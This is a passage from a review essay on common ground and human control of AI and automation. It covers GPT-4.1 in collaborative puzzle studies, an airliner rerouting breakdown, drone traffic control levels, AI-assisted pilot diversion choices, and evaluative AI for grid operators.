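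The partners showed little sign of developing a joint vocabulary. GPT-4.1 kept writing phrases like "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" where a person would write "the checkerboard". The partners used few of the same phrases, and when they had a shared view, that number fell from puzzle to puzzle.

Some Helpers did adopt one habit from the model. GPT-4.1 needed an identification number to move a piece, so it mentioned these numbers in its messages, and these Helpers began to give instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". This resembles a conceptual pact, but only the person adapted. The number makes clear which piece the model will move, but a Helper who can't see the board must still rely on the model's description to know what that piece looks like.

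### "Is that right?"

In one exchange, a person was the Worker and GPT-4.1 was a Helper that couldn't see the board. The model told her to place a beige piece with a criss-cross pattern in the top right corner, and she checked by asking "is that right?" It replied that it couldn't see her progress and told her where to put the next piece.

The first part of this reply was true, and a human Helper might have said the same. But the model had the target, and it could have asked her what she had placed or described the corner again for her to compare. Instead, it moved on as if the step were finished, though nobody had checked it. She could easily have taken the new instruction to mean that the last piece was right.

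Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people asked fewer questions over time because the model didn't build on the ones they asked. This is plausible, but the significant decline they report in Workers' questions comes from the sessions with a shared view, where people may have had less to ask. Comparing the sessions with and without a shared view gives better evidence that not having one discouraged checking.

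Even with the shared view, corrections didn't always last. One Helper asked GPT-4.1 to add a cream piece with horizontal lines and then to rotate it by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the model placed the same piece unrotated, and she had to repeat the correction. She hadn't told it that the rotation would carry over, though a human partner might have guessed. Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, found a similar weakness when they paired two copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The pairs solved 60.5% of 400 puzzles, and unsuccessful pairs often repeated an approach that had already failed. Adding warnings about the most common failures to the prompts raised the success rate to 70.5%, so instructions can fix part of the problem.

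### How much weight the results can bear

The accuracy result is the strongest because its test accounted for each person solving several puzzles. The tests behind the drop in clarifications and repairs apparently did not. They used the Mann-Whitney U statistic, which can't be larger than the product of the two group sizes. With ten people in each group, the maximum is 100, but the reported values are 433 and 612.5. The tests must therefore have counted each person several times, probably once per puzzle, which makes a difference look more certain than it is.

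Two of the reported trends fall just short of significance at the usual 5% level, which requires an F above about 4.20 with 1 and 28 degrees of freedom. F is 3.91 for the fall in the number of words GPT-4.1 used as a Helper without the shared view, and 4.04 for the shortening of phrases with the shared view. Both exceed 3.84, the threshold for very large samples, which the software may have used. The main conclusions don't depend on either trend.

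GPT-5.2 labelled the grounding acts, and Poelitz and colleagues rely on earlier studies to show that language models can do this well. The labels matter most for clarifications, which were also hard for Shaikh and colleagues' labeller.

The comparison with human pairs is the weakest part, because the benchmark has no human pairs of its own. The students in Gergle's study spoke to each other, chose from eight blocks instead of 24, and were told to finish as quickly as possible. Two people typing might also have checked less than the students did. Testing human pairs in the same chat window would show how much of the difference comes from the AI partner.

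### Replaying the puzzle with newer models

GPT-4.1 is now an old model. A follow-up paper, *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on recorded moments when a person without a view told the AI Worker to place a piece. Each test replayed a single turn, so the results show what a model would do next but not how a whole session would go.

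| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct piece, pieces shown as images | 53% | 58% | 67% |
| Correct piece, pieces described in text | 66% | 72% | 70% |
| Turns with a clarification question (images) | 3.5% | 16.7% | 6.2% |

(The accuracy figures cover the turns on which a model placed a piece in both formats.)

Some of the errors came from vision, since the two older models did much better when they received the pieces as text. Even with text, all three models chose the wrong piece more than a quarter of the time. GPT-5 asked the most questions. With images, it was about twice as likely to ask on turns where the original Worker had gone wrong (22%) as on turns where the Worker had been right (11%). GPT-5.5 chose more accurately with images but asked much less often.

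The researchers then asked why the models ask so rarely. They had each model state how likely it thought each piece was to be the intended one, and measured how widely it spread these probabilities using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to piece i. If the model thinks n pieces are equally likely and rules out the rest, H is ln n. When the researchers rewrote clear instructions as vague ones, the average rose from 1.29 to 2.77, which is roughly the difference between hesitating over four pieces and hesitating over sixteen. The models also held back more often instead of placing something. They could therefore tell when an instruction was vague.

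The models were much worse at noticing lookalikes. Suppose a Helper asks for "the pink spiral piece" and there are two pink spirals. When the researchers added lookalikes like this to the set, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but entropy hardly changed. A model often shifted its best guess to a lookalike, with almost as much confidence as it had had in the right piece, instead of dividing its probability between the candidates.

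The Helper can't see the pieces, so she doesn't know there is a second pink spiral. The model can see it but doesn't register the ambiguity, so neither of them raises it. Marta and her agent were in the same position with the word "inactive". Training a model to ask when it is unsure won't catch this kind of misunderstanding unless its uncertainty also becomes more accurate.

A second model that monitors the conversation may not catch it either. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) tested vision-language models on recorded conversations between people whose maps differed and found that some models overestimated how much common ground the two people had.

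### What people accept when they can't see

The follow-up also tested whether people could catch these errors. It recruited 210 people, who read recorded sessions from the Helper's side up to a reply from GPT-4.1. They judged how likely it was that the model had placed the right piece and chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. The recordings came from the first two puzzles played without a view, where only 36% of placements were correct. Each person saw one version of the replies:

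| Version | Judged likelihood that the piece was right | How confident the model sounded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original message, board hidden | 78 out of 100 | 86 out of 100 |
| Original message plus a precise description of the piece | 67 | 86 |
| Description plus a warning on about half the wrong moves | 56 | 59 |
| Description plus a warning when the model's entropy was high | 62 | 57 |
| Original message, board visible | 54 | 83 |

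People who had only the original message accepted 78% of the wrong placements, and their ratings separated right from wrong placements no better than chance. The model often just repeated the Helper's words. If she asked for "the pink piece", it reported placing the pink piece, even though several pieces were pink.

The model sounded almost as confident to people who could see the board as to people who couldn't, but those who could see it were much less inclined to believe the model. Seeing the piece let them discount a confident message, even though what the model wrote had not changed.

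Under ideal conditions, words could largely substitute for a shared view. With a precise description and well-placed warnings, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the correct ones. At the accuracy of these recordings, 64 of every 100 placements would be wrong. A Helper would let about 50 of those through with the original messages, and about 23 with the descriptions and warnings.

But the researchers could place the warnings well only because they already knew which moves were wrong. When they used the model's own entropy to place the warnings, people thought the model was less confident but did not get the same help in telling right moves from wrong ones. On these recordings, the model's stated beliefs predicted its errors no better than chance.

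The precise descriptions are more practical, since a system can report what it has done without detecting its error. A Helper who asked for a pink spiral and reads that the model has placed a pink checkerboard can spot the error herself. This works only if the system describes its action accurately, and a model that has mistaken one pattern for another may repeat the mistake in its report. A picture of the board avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the model to identify the pattern.

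The participants were also judging somebody else's session, and their choices had no consequences. People affected by the result might check more carefully, or they might get tired and check less.

### Seeing, correcting and control

The puzzle studies support control through visible actions more clearly than control through common ground. A Helper watching through a hidden camera would see the same wrong pieces as one whose partner knew about the view. She needs this information to notice an error, but her partner doesn't need to know she has it.

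Common ground matters more for the correction that follows. "Not that one, the other spiral" is useless if the Worker can't tell which spiral she is looking at. The rotated displays show how much harder the job becomes when two people see the same board differently.

Common ground would also have made control less tiring. In the benchmark, the shared view led to better solutions, but accuracy didn't improve from puzzle to puzzle and the joint vocabulary didn't grow. People seem to have used the view to fix mistakes one at a time, which gave them control only while they were watching. A person supervising an agent through hundreds of actions can't keep repeating the same correction, so she needs some of her corrections to still apply to later actions.

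Seeing the board also helped because the Helper had a target to compare it with. A supervisor who watches an agent's every click but has no independent idea of the right result is like a Helper without the target. She can describe what the agent did but may not be able to tell whether it was a mistake.

Marta did have something like a target, because she knew who was on leave. A list of the accounts, sent before the agent acted, would have let her use that knowledge, but only if it included names. Account numbers alone would have shown her exactly what the agent was about to do, in a form she couldn't check against anything she knew.

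## Air traffic control as joint work with automation

The puzzle studies involved two partners and one small board, but an air traffic controller works on each flight with its pilots, an airline dispatcher, other controllers and a growing amount of software, each with different information about it. One influential theory of this kind of teamwork treats common ground as one of three things partners need, and describes how they can lose it without noticing.

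### Three requirements for working together

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extends Herbert Clark's account of conversation to other activities, from relay races to driving in traffic. Klein and colleagues call an activity joint if the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the others do. Two researchers who write separate halves of a paper and combine them at the end are only working in parallel.

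Joint activity also needs what Klein and colleagues call a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to help with coordination. Each party agrees to put some of its own goals second, help repair misunderstandings, and tell the others before dropping out. In one of their examples, Bob follows Alice's car home from a party because he doesn't know the way. If they have both agreed to this, Alice will drive more slowly than usual and avoid complicated shortcuts. If a friend made the arrangement for them, Bob can't be sure Alice agreed to it. When she turns down several side streets, he may decide she is lost and stop following, and she may circle back to look for him.

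The partners then need common ground, interpredictability and directability. Interpredictability means each partner can anticipate what the others will do and how long it will take. Directability means each can redirect the others as conditions change.

Common ground, prediction and direction depend on one another. Common ground is the main basis for prediction. A relay runner who hears "stick" from behind reaches back for the baton because both runners know the routine. Directing a partner requires prediction, since Alice has no reason to signal to Bob unless she expects him to miss a turning. Bob then needs common ground to interpret her signal. Each time one partner redirects the other, some earlier predictions become wrong, so the partners have to update their common ground.

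Klein and colleagues take the idea of directability from *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002), which pairs it with observability. Users need to see what an automated agent is doing and what it will do next, and to be able to redirect it easily. This requires less than common ground does, because the agent doesn't have to know anything about the user.

It is unclear whether software can keep to a Basic Compact. Klein, Woods and colleagues point out in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that partners often rely on subtle signals to tell whether the others are still taking part. A program that has reached the limits of its competence may give no such signal.

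### A refusal that went wrong

Klein and colleagues describe a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami in which common ground between people broke down. After take-off, the airline's dispatcher noticed a line of thunderstorms and proposed a new route. The captain agreed, and the first air traffic control centre approved it. The dispatcher was responsible for about 30 other aircraft and considered the matter closed.

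The next centre to take over the flight rejected the new route and put the aircraft back on its original plan. The captain complied, assuming that the controller there knew about the storms. But the controller had incomplete weather data and was concentrating on north-south traffic along Florida's east coast. The original route trapped the aircraft south of the storms, where it circled until it began to run low on fuel. The crew then flew through the storms to Miami, the only usable airfield in the area.

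Klein and colleagues call this pattern the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. Applied to the flight, it has four steps:

1. The captain believes that the controller knows about the storms.
2. The controller doesn't know about them, and doesn't know that there is anything to find out.
3. The controller therefore asks no questions.
4. The captain takes the lack of questions as confirmation that the controller knows.

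Neither of them can detect the mismatch from the conversation, because a controller who knew about the storms would have been just as quiet.

Clark's "joint action ladder" helps to explain the captain's mistake. To respond properly to a message, a person has to attend to it, perceive it, understand it and act on it. Acting on a message is usually good evidence of having understood it, but merely receiving it is poor evidence. The controller acted on the new route by rejecting it. But a person can reject a route without understanding its purpose, so even acting on a message may not show that the person understood it.

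Having people report back what they have done doesn't always help. In another case, Gary asks his associate Veronica to give a colleague the "presentation" from a talk in Scotland. She sends the slides, unaware that he also means the handouts for an exercise. Klein and colleagues doubt that she would have reported back in enough detail to expose the problem, since she didn't know the request was ambiguous. They think Gary should have explained that he wanted the colleague to run the same session in Vienna. Similarly, if the flight's new route had come with the note "rerouted to avoid thunderstorms", the second centre would have known the reason for the change it was about to undo.

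The Miami flight weakens the argument that control by refusal needs no common ground. The controller had the authority to refuse, and the refusal took effect at once. Returning to the original plan looked safe because the controller didn't know why it had changed. But the controller presumably didn't want an aircraft to run low on fuel beside a storm, so the outcome didn't reflect the controller's own reasons.

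Everyone involved was human, so the case is not direct evidence about automation. They shared training and a language, and any of them could have asked a question. A controller and a route-planning program would start with less common ground.

Some researchers doubt that common ground explains such cases. Koschmann and LeBaron (2003), in *Reconsidering Common Ground*, had difficulty applying Clark's theory to work in an operating theatre. They concluded that common ground is a confusing metaphor and suggested describing joint activity without it. Their criticism is fair if the term suggests a store of shared facts that a team either has or lacks. Klein and colleagues try to avoid this by treating common ground as a continual process of testing and repair. One can also describe what went wrong on the Miami flight without the metaphor, by listing what each person knew and believed the others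 knew.

### Six levels of control

The Joint Control Framework (Lundberg and Johansson, 2020) lets researchers make such a list for people who work with automation. *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* (2021), a study from Linköping University in Sweden, applies it to drones over cities. The framework sorts what people perceive, decide and do into six levels, from why they act at the top to how they do it at the bottom.

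| Level | Question | Example from drone traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation is this? | A conflict between two delivery services |
| 5. Effects | What should change? | Fewer conflicts, or less noise for residents |
| 4. Values | How much is enough, and what gives way to what? | The number of conflicts that is acceptable |
| 3. Generic plans | What type of plan fits? | A no-fly zone around a delivery hub |
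| 2. Implementation | How does the plan work here? | The zone's exact position and height |
| 1. Physical | Where are things, and how do they move? | The position and steering of each drone |

An analyst begins with a process map, which shows who controls which process and through what interface. Here a controller manages the drone traffic through a screen. The analyst then draws the Score, a chart with time running left to right and the six levels running bottom to top. Each perception, decision or action is a dot. Finally, the analyst divides the chart into episodes and checks that every dot is on the right level.

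### Three minutes of drone traffic

Controllers can handle only about 7 to 15 ordinary aircraft in a sector at once, because they monitor each one and speak to its pilot. They can't do this for hundreds of drones, so the Linköping researchers imagined a system that manages individual flights while a controller sets the rules. They built a simulator and played through a case in which two delivery services had routes that crossed. The case originally started with the drones already in the air, but the researchers changed it so that the controller could resolve the conflicts before either service started.

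The controller in this episode wants an efficient airspace, which is a level 5 goal. She looks at the two services and fast-forwards the simulation to see the traffic once it has built up. Red crosses mark where the simulator predicts conflicts. She judges that there are too many (level 4) and starts with the traffic that crosses the delivery hubs. She puts a no-fly zone around each hub (level 3), adjusts the zones (level 2) and runs the simulation again. Some routes still cross between the hubs and the customers, so she separates them by altitude. The episode takes 3 minutes and 23 seconds. Four times, she makes a judgement on the upper levels, acts on the lower ones, checks the result and goes back up.

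On levels 1 to 3, the controller and the system work from the same routes, zones and predicted conflicts, and when she moves a zone, the drone services have to renegotiate their plans. The display shows nothing on levels 4 to 6. It doesn't show how many conflicts would be acceptable or what else the traffic rules are meant to achieve, and it gives her little help in asking whether conflicts between drones are the main problem. The background is an aerial photograph without data on noise or crowds, so a controller worried about a drone falling on football fans would have to remember the match herself while the red crosses kept drawing her attention to the routes.

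Even on the lower levels, the episode shows shared information more clearly than common ground. The researchers left the automation's internal workings out of the Score, so the Score can't show how the system interpreted the controller's intentions. They also developed the design in two workshops, with four and five participants, and haven't tested it in the field. The episode is best read as a demonstration of the method.

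### How freedom on one level limits freedom on another

Participants in the first workshop called automation they had to obey "the Computer in Brussels". The study's main argument is that such a system can take away a controller's freedom on levels it doesn't appear to affect.

In the second workshop, the controllers discussed an ambulance helicopter that approaches at low altitude and might land somewhere other than the hospital. They could protect it by reserving a tube of airspace for it. But if the designers had built the system around free flight, in which drones choose their own paths between no-fly zones, and had given it no concept of a tube, a controller might see that a tube was the best solution and have no way to create one. She could still reframe the situation on level 6, but the designers would have removed the matching plan from level 3. After years with the system, she might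 no longer think of tubes.

Freedom on a lower level can also reduce freedom on a higher one. A controller who steered every drone herself would have complete freedom on level 1 but no time to plan. The study therefore argues that automating the steering can increase human autonomy, because it leaves people free to set goals and rules. That autonomy goes to whoever sets them, however, and in the proposed design, regulations limit what the controllers can do on levels 4 to 6. In return for giving up steering, controllers gain freedom mostly on levels 2 and 3, while regulators, local governments and system designers make many of the larger choices.

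If the controller acts only after the drones have taken off, she has fewer options and less time to reconsider what the problem is. Making the system more efficient can also discourage her from reconsidering it, because a display that resolves conflicts faster makes it easier to keep resolving them without ever asking whether something else matters more.

### Accepting a proposed route

Suppose a system proposes sending a flight 40 miles west of its planned route, and a controller has half a minute to accept. She can see the new route on her screen and check it against other traffic. She probably recognises it as a detour around weather. But the display doesn't show that the system has added 12 minutes to the flight to stay 10 miles further from the storm, a trade-off on level 4 that she might have made differently. It also doesn't show whether the system has accounted for the sector to the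 west already being crowded, which may be what matters most to her.

If she accepts, she is, like Marta, approving a trade-off she doesn't know about. If she refuses, a bare "no" doesn't show whether she objects to this particular line, the extra 12 minutes or any route through the western sector, so the system's next proposal may have the same fault.

The controller doesn't need an explanation on all six levels and wouldn't have time to read one. The system could add one line: "12 minutes longer, to stay 30 miles from the storm instead of 20". If she could answer "20 is enough", the system would learn more from her refusal. A pilot who receives a recommendation about where to divert needs much the same information.

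*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes CODA, a current project that avoids part of the problem by limiting its assistant to less critical tasks. The controller still keeps aircraft apart and resolves conflicts. The assistant has three modes. In the first, it only monitors and informs. In the second, it recommends an action and waits for the controller to confirm. In the third, it starts the task and notifies the controller, who can veto it.

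Her silence therefore stops an action in the second mode and lets it go ahead in the third. Clark and Brennan thought that treating silence as acceptance was too weak a standard for conversation. It seems especially weak here because CODA is meant to help at peaks in demand, when a controller has little attention to spare for a veto. The designers try to compensate by keeping the mode and the owner of each task visible. Their paper specifies the design and reports what expert controllers wanted from it, but doesn't test whether controllers would veto the right actions.

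### Who does the work of building common ground

The controller could do more with her half-minute if the system did more of the explaining. *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* (Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik, 2022) analyses what a military agent and its operator need to share. Its abstract describes grounding between people and machines as typically one-sided, because the person does almost all the work, and fixed, because the agent doesn't adapt to what the person knows, prefers and expects.

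Wray and colleagues assumed this in their analysis and didn't measure it. Later experiments partly support it, since GPT-5 without special instructions didn't build on tangram descriptions that its human partner had already understood. CODA would adapt more to the controller, because it may use signals such as heart rate and brain activity to judge how busy or tired she is. But these signals wouldn't show whether she had understood a proposal.

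The analysis uses an example from air defence. An agent plans to send a friendly aircraft, hawk1, to identify track 313, which may be hostile. The operator orders hawk1 to go on patrol instead. She may not have noticed track 313, or she may know that somebody else has already targeted it. Or she may be following new tactics of ignoring aircraft that aren't heading towards friendly forces, while the agent still applies the old ones.

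The order fits all three explanations, but each calls for a different response. If she missed the track, the agent should point it out. If another unit is dealing with the track, the agent should keep watching it and not conclude from her order that the track is harmless. If the tactics have changed, somebody needs to update the agent. An agent that simply obeyed would be directable, but it would not alert her to the missed track in the first case and could repeat its own mistake in the third.

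Wray and colleagues sort such gaps by whether the shared information arose before the task, during it, or in the present situation. They also distinguish between what two partners know through their own history together and what they know as members of the same community. They consider two gaps the most urgent. The first is that people and agents often start with too little common ground, particularly about tactics and unwritten norms that keep changing. The second is that people and agents perceive the world differently, so an agent may have no definition for an operator's phrase such as "fast-moving threats". This ranking is informed opinion, based on the researchers' own experience, advice from other experts and documents such as procurement requirements.

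One complaint, from Wray and colleagues, was that an agent couldn't understand a reference to a problem it had solved with the operator the day before. That complaint is now dated, because some assistants keep a memory of earlier sessions, though they may still draw the wrong lessons from them.

As a remedy, they propose that an agent keep three models, called Me, They and We. Me holds what the agent knows, They holds its estimate of what the operator knows, and We holds where the two agree or may disagree. In the example, the order to go on patrol would make the agent less sure that the operator had seen track 313, so it could ask her. It should raise only the mismatches that matter, since reporting all of them could overwhelm her. If there is no time to settle a difference during a mission, she could teach the agent afterwards.

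This would make grounding less one-sided, but Wray and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis. The They model could also be wrong. If the agent wrongly concluded that the operator had seen the track, it would not mention it, and the agent and operator would be in the same position as the captain and the controller on the Miami flight. The operator could correct the model more easily if she could see it.

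### Checklists for designers and questions for users

Two recent papers provide tools for applying joint activity theory to particular systems. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) presents fourteen rules of thumb for designers. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) provides researchers with two questionnaires for users to complete.

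The fourteen heuristics cover five functions: detecting events, making sense of them, adapting, shifting perspective and coordinating. Several correspond closely to interpredictability and directability. A display should make the current mode clear and let users predict what the automation will do next. Users should be able to take full control and have enough time to do so. Jalaeian and colleagues illustrate the danger with the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to override it, in two crashes that killed 346 people.

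The last heuristic, the most useful against unnoticed breakdowns, is for designers to reveal where the automation's model of the world is wrong, even when the automation can't detect the error. A display can do this by showing the system's interpretation next to other evidence. If the route planner's weather map is an hour old, showing it beside the live radar lets the controller see the difference.

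Jalaeian and colleagues drew on 120 articles to write their fourteen heuristics, and revised them after eight practitioners, and then another thirteen, had used them to evaluate technologies. They say the heuristics still need empirical testing. The heuristics mostly concern what the system shows the user. None requires the system to check what the user has understood, so a design could satisfy all fourteen and leave grounding largely one-sided.

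Attig and colleagues' questionnaires measure how a person perceives their partnership with an AI system. With the Perceived Cooperativity Scale, which is based on joint activity theory, people rate a partner's behaviour in a single task, including whether it was predictable, open to direction and aware of its own limits. The Teaming Perception Scale measures the sense of being a team, which may develop over repeated tasks. It covers the team as a whole, the person's own contribution and the AI system's support. Across three studies, 409 people played a cooperative card game, used a language model or worked with a decision-support system, and both scales distinguished better partners from worse ones. The scales also have versions for human partners, so researchers can compare how people perceive human and AI partners.

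A design team could use the heuristics to find faults in a prototype and the scales to learn whether users notice any improvement. Neither measures common ground directly. Attig and colleagues say their scales measure people's perceptions and experience, not the outcome of the cooperation.

Those perceptions can be favourable even when there is little shared understanding. Before the storms closed in, the captain might well have honestly rated the controller as clear, predictable and cooperative, without knowing what the controller was missing. Common ground depends on what both parties know, and a questionnaire given to one of them can reveal only that person's side. Zheng and colleagues found evidence of such a gap in an experiment where people who had answered an assistant's questions felt better understood and accepted more of its faulty recommendations.

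Scores could also be too low. A system that interrupts a busy controller to ask what she means may annoy her and get a poor rating, even if the question prevents a mistake. A company that tuned its system to raise these scores might remove some of the checking that human control requires.

To measure shared understanding, researchers would need to compare information from both the controller and the system. They could pause a simulation and ask the controller why the system proposed a route and what would make it propose another. They could then check her answers against the system's records and test runs, and check the system's record of her instructions against what she says she meant. On the Miami flight, it would have been enough to ask the second controller why the dispatcher had changed the route.

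## Pilots choosing where to divert with AI advice

A flight diverts when it can't reach its planned destination, for instance because an engine fails or a passenger falls seriously ill. The crew must then choose another airport, sometimes within minutes, weighing the weather, runways, remaining fuel and the airline's preferences. Many airlines teach pilots to do this in a fixed order called FOR-DEC: facts, options, risks and benefits, then decision, execution and check. The dash stands for a pause to reflect before deciding.

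An AI system that only recommends an airport skips the steps that lead to a decision. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Recommendations* that this makes the pilot reason backward, starting from the recommended airport and looking for anything that might rule it out. They compared this with what they call continuous support, which gives her small pieces of information throughout the flight, such as a warning that a nearby runway is wet, but never recommends an airport. She can then reason forward from the situation to her own choice.

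### Four versions of one system

Thirty-two professional pilots from four German airlines took part one at a time in a flight simulator with a tablet beside it. Every version of the system showed a table of nearby airports with their runways, weather, flying time and the fuel remaining on arrival. Eight pilots used each version.

| Version | During normal flight | In the emergency |
| --- | --- | --- |
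| Baseline | Nothing | The table alone |
| Recommendations | Nothing | The table, with up to three recommended airports and the system's criteria |
| Continuous support | The table, with possible problems in yellow or red | The same, adjusted to the type of emergency |
| Both | As with continuous support | As with recommendations |

The "AI" was a formula that the researchers had tuned by hand:

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ

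Here sᵢ measures how well an airport meets criterion i, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. Missing a criterion lowered an airport's score more than exceeding one raised it. With so many criteria, the pilots would have found it hard to work out why one airport ranked above another, even though the method didn't use machine learning.

Each pilot faced three emergencies. In the first, an engine failed soon after take-off from Geneva, and the system sensibly recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The system recommended Casablanca, although four pilots who helped prepare the study had said they would rather stay in Europe. Nearly everyone chose the recommended airport in both cases. Seven of the eight pilots with the baseline version did too, so the advice had no visible effect on the choice.

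The third emergency included a deliberate flaw in the system's advice. Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing, and the system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. But other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert there, and the system's formula included no data on traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the system ignored anything not shown in the table, and had encouraged them to consider other factors.

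| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

(The remaining pilots avoided Hanover for other reasons.)

The pilots with the baseline version show that professionals think of traffic when nothing distracts them. Most of the pilots who got recommendations didn't think of it, even though they knew in general terms that the system might be missing something. The two who did had both ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options.

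Continuous support can also steer pilots, much as a recommendation does, if its hints are badly chosen. The system marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. Pilots with the baseline version dismissed the wet runway in a few words or didn't mention it, but several with the AI versions found the red hard to ignore. One of them looked at Hanover partly because of the red marking, although he knew that Berlin's runway was fine.

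The study had eight pilots in each group, and its results support a narrower claim than its argument needs. Recommendations led to significantly more overreliance than the baseline (p = 0.02, one-sided), but continuous support did not. Zhang and colleagues did not report a direct test of recommendations against continuous support. Applying the same kind of test to their counts gives p ≈ 0.30 for six against four and p ≈ 0.16 for six against three. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that a finished recommendation can narrow a pilot's thinking, but only suggestive evidence that continuous support avoids this.

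### Decision times and the pilots' questions

In an emergency, pilots decided no faster with recommendations than with continuous support, so recommendations didn't offer a time saving that might have justified some overreliance. After the engine failure, pilots decided an average of 85 seconds faster than with the baseline when they had recommendations, 99 seconds faster with continuous support and 119 seconds faster with both. In the medical emergency, pilots with both were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though the difference wasn't significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07). When Hamburg closed, there was no hurry, and decision times didn't differ between versions.

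Timing started only when the pilot opened the system or switched it to emergency mode. Pilots with continuous support had already studied the airports by then, so some of the time they saved came from doing work earlier. This is still a benefit, because time is more critical once the passenger has collapsed.

Zhang and colleagues recorded what pilots asked while using the system, but didn't test what they understood about it. Three pilots asked why the system had recommended a particular airport. Seventeen asked what its figures covered, such as whether the flying time included the approach or the fuel figure included the final reserve. Their questions were about shared meaning, like the one Marta never asked about "inactive". A pilot who wrongly assumes that the fuel figure includes the reserve could misjudge an airport even if she knows every weight in the formula.

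Each pilot also worked alone, whereas an airliner normally has two pilots, and the second might have asked about the traffic. The simulation left out most conversation with controllers and the airline.

### Whether explanations close the gap

The recommendations in this study already came with a simple explanation. The system displayed its criteria and coloured the ones that an airport missed or barely met. This explanation was accurate, but it could only show how Hanover scored on the factors in the formula, which didn't include traffic.

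Fuller explanations have also had mixed results. Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), describes an online experiment in which 200 people read short biographies and guessed each person's profession with advice from an AI system. Some also saw which parts of the text had influenced the advice. These explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when decisions were easy, helped less as decisions got harder, and tended to increase overreliance on the hardest ones. In another experiment, 34 people identified images while the researchers estimated their mental workload from brain activity, and explanations had no significant effect.

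Zhang suggests that people can use an explanation to check advice when they already have some idea of the answer. Someone with no idea has nothing to compare the explanation with, so the recommendation is their best clue. If this is right, explanations help least with the difficult decisions where people most want AI support.

Some evidence also favours explanations. Zhang cites a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced overreliance when they made the advice easier to check. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that people were better at judging answers when they could look at a source. By this standard, "Hanover meets all your criteria" is a poor explanation because it gives the pilot little to check. "This ranking doesn't include traffic at the airport" would be better because she would know what to ask air traffic control.

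In *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026) argue that when a machine takes over the decisions, the person's job changes from controlling a process to monitoring it. She is still responsible for the result, but she gets less practice and has fewer chances to influence it. Even a good explanation would leave her in the role of approving outputs, though it may help her judge a particular one.

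One proposal is to divide a large AI system into small agents called primitives, each simple enough for a person to understand. The person's role would become setting the strategy and deciding which primitives to use. To find suitable primitives, designers break a job down into goals and subtasks, then rate each subtask on how clear its purpose is, how easily people can follow its steps, and whether it is a manageable size. For a railway controller, listing the trains that will cross a blocked section during a given period is a good candidate, while "select the best rerouting strategy" is a poor one because it hides several trade-offs.

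Designers set the meaning of a primitive, as they do for a lift button, so the controller needn't establish it during a crisis. The difficulty is in combining primitives, because twenty simple agents can interact in ways nobody foresees, and a person directing all of them may become overloaded. Dettling and colleagues include both problems in their ratings, but they haven't yet built or tested a system. The literature they cite gives good reason to worry about passive monitoring, but it is still unknown whether primitives would solve that problem.

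### Evidence for and against several options

Evaluative AI is another way to keep the person active. Miller (2023) proposed it in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* as a replacement for systems that recommend an answer and then justify it. An evaluative system helps the person test her own hypotheses by giving evidence for and against each one, and needn't identify the best one. A doctor who suspects pneumonia could ask for the evidence for and against that diagnosis, then do the same for heart failure.

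Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version that uses a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e, this is

log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

A positive value supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. People who received evidence in this form made more accurate decisions and relied less on the system than people who received a recommendation or only an explanation. They were also slightly more likely to reject useful help than people who received a recommendation.

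This approach takes more effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation, and that the extra work is worthwhile mainly when the stakes are high and there is time to explore. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best when people have to make a very large number of decisions.

Electricity grid operators often do have time to explore their options. A line is congested when its load is near or above the safe limit. Operators can relieve congestion by switching connections so that power takes another route. This is cheap, but there are too many combinations to examine by hand. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe software that searches these combinations for the Dutch grid operator TenneT up to a day ahead. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025),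 the tool has shown that even simple switching plans could reduce line congestion by 10–20%.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, presents GridOptions as an example of evaluative AI used in a control room. The tool searches for distinct plans that balance security and simplicity differently, and shows the advantages and disadvantages of each so that operators can compare them. The operators then decide what to do and carry it out themselves.

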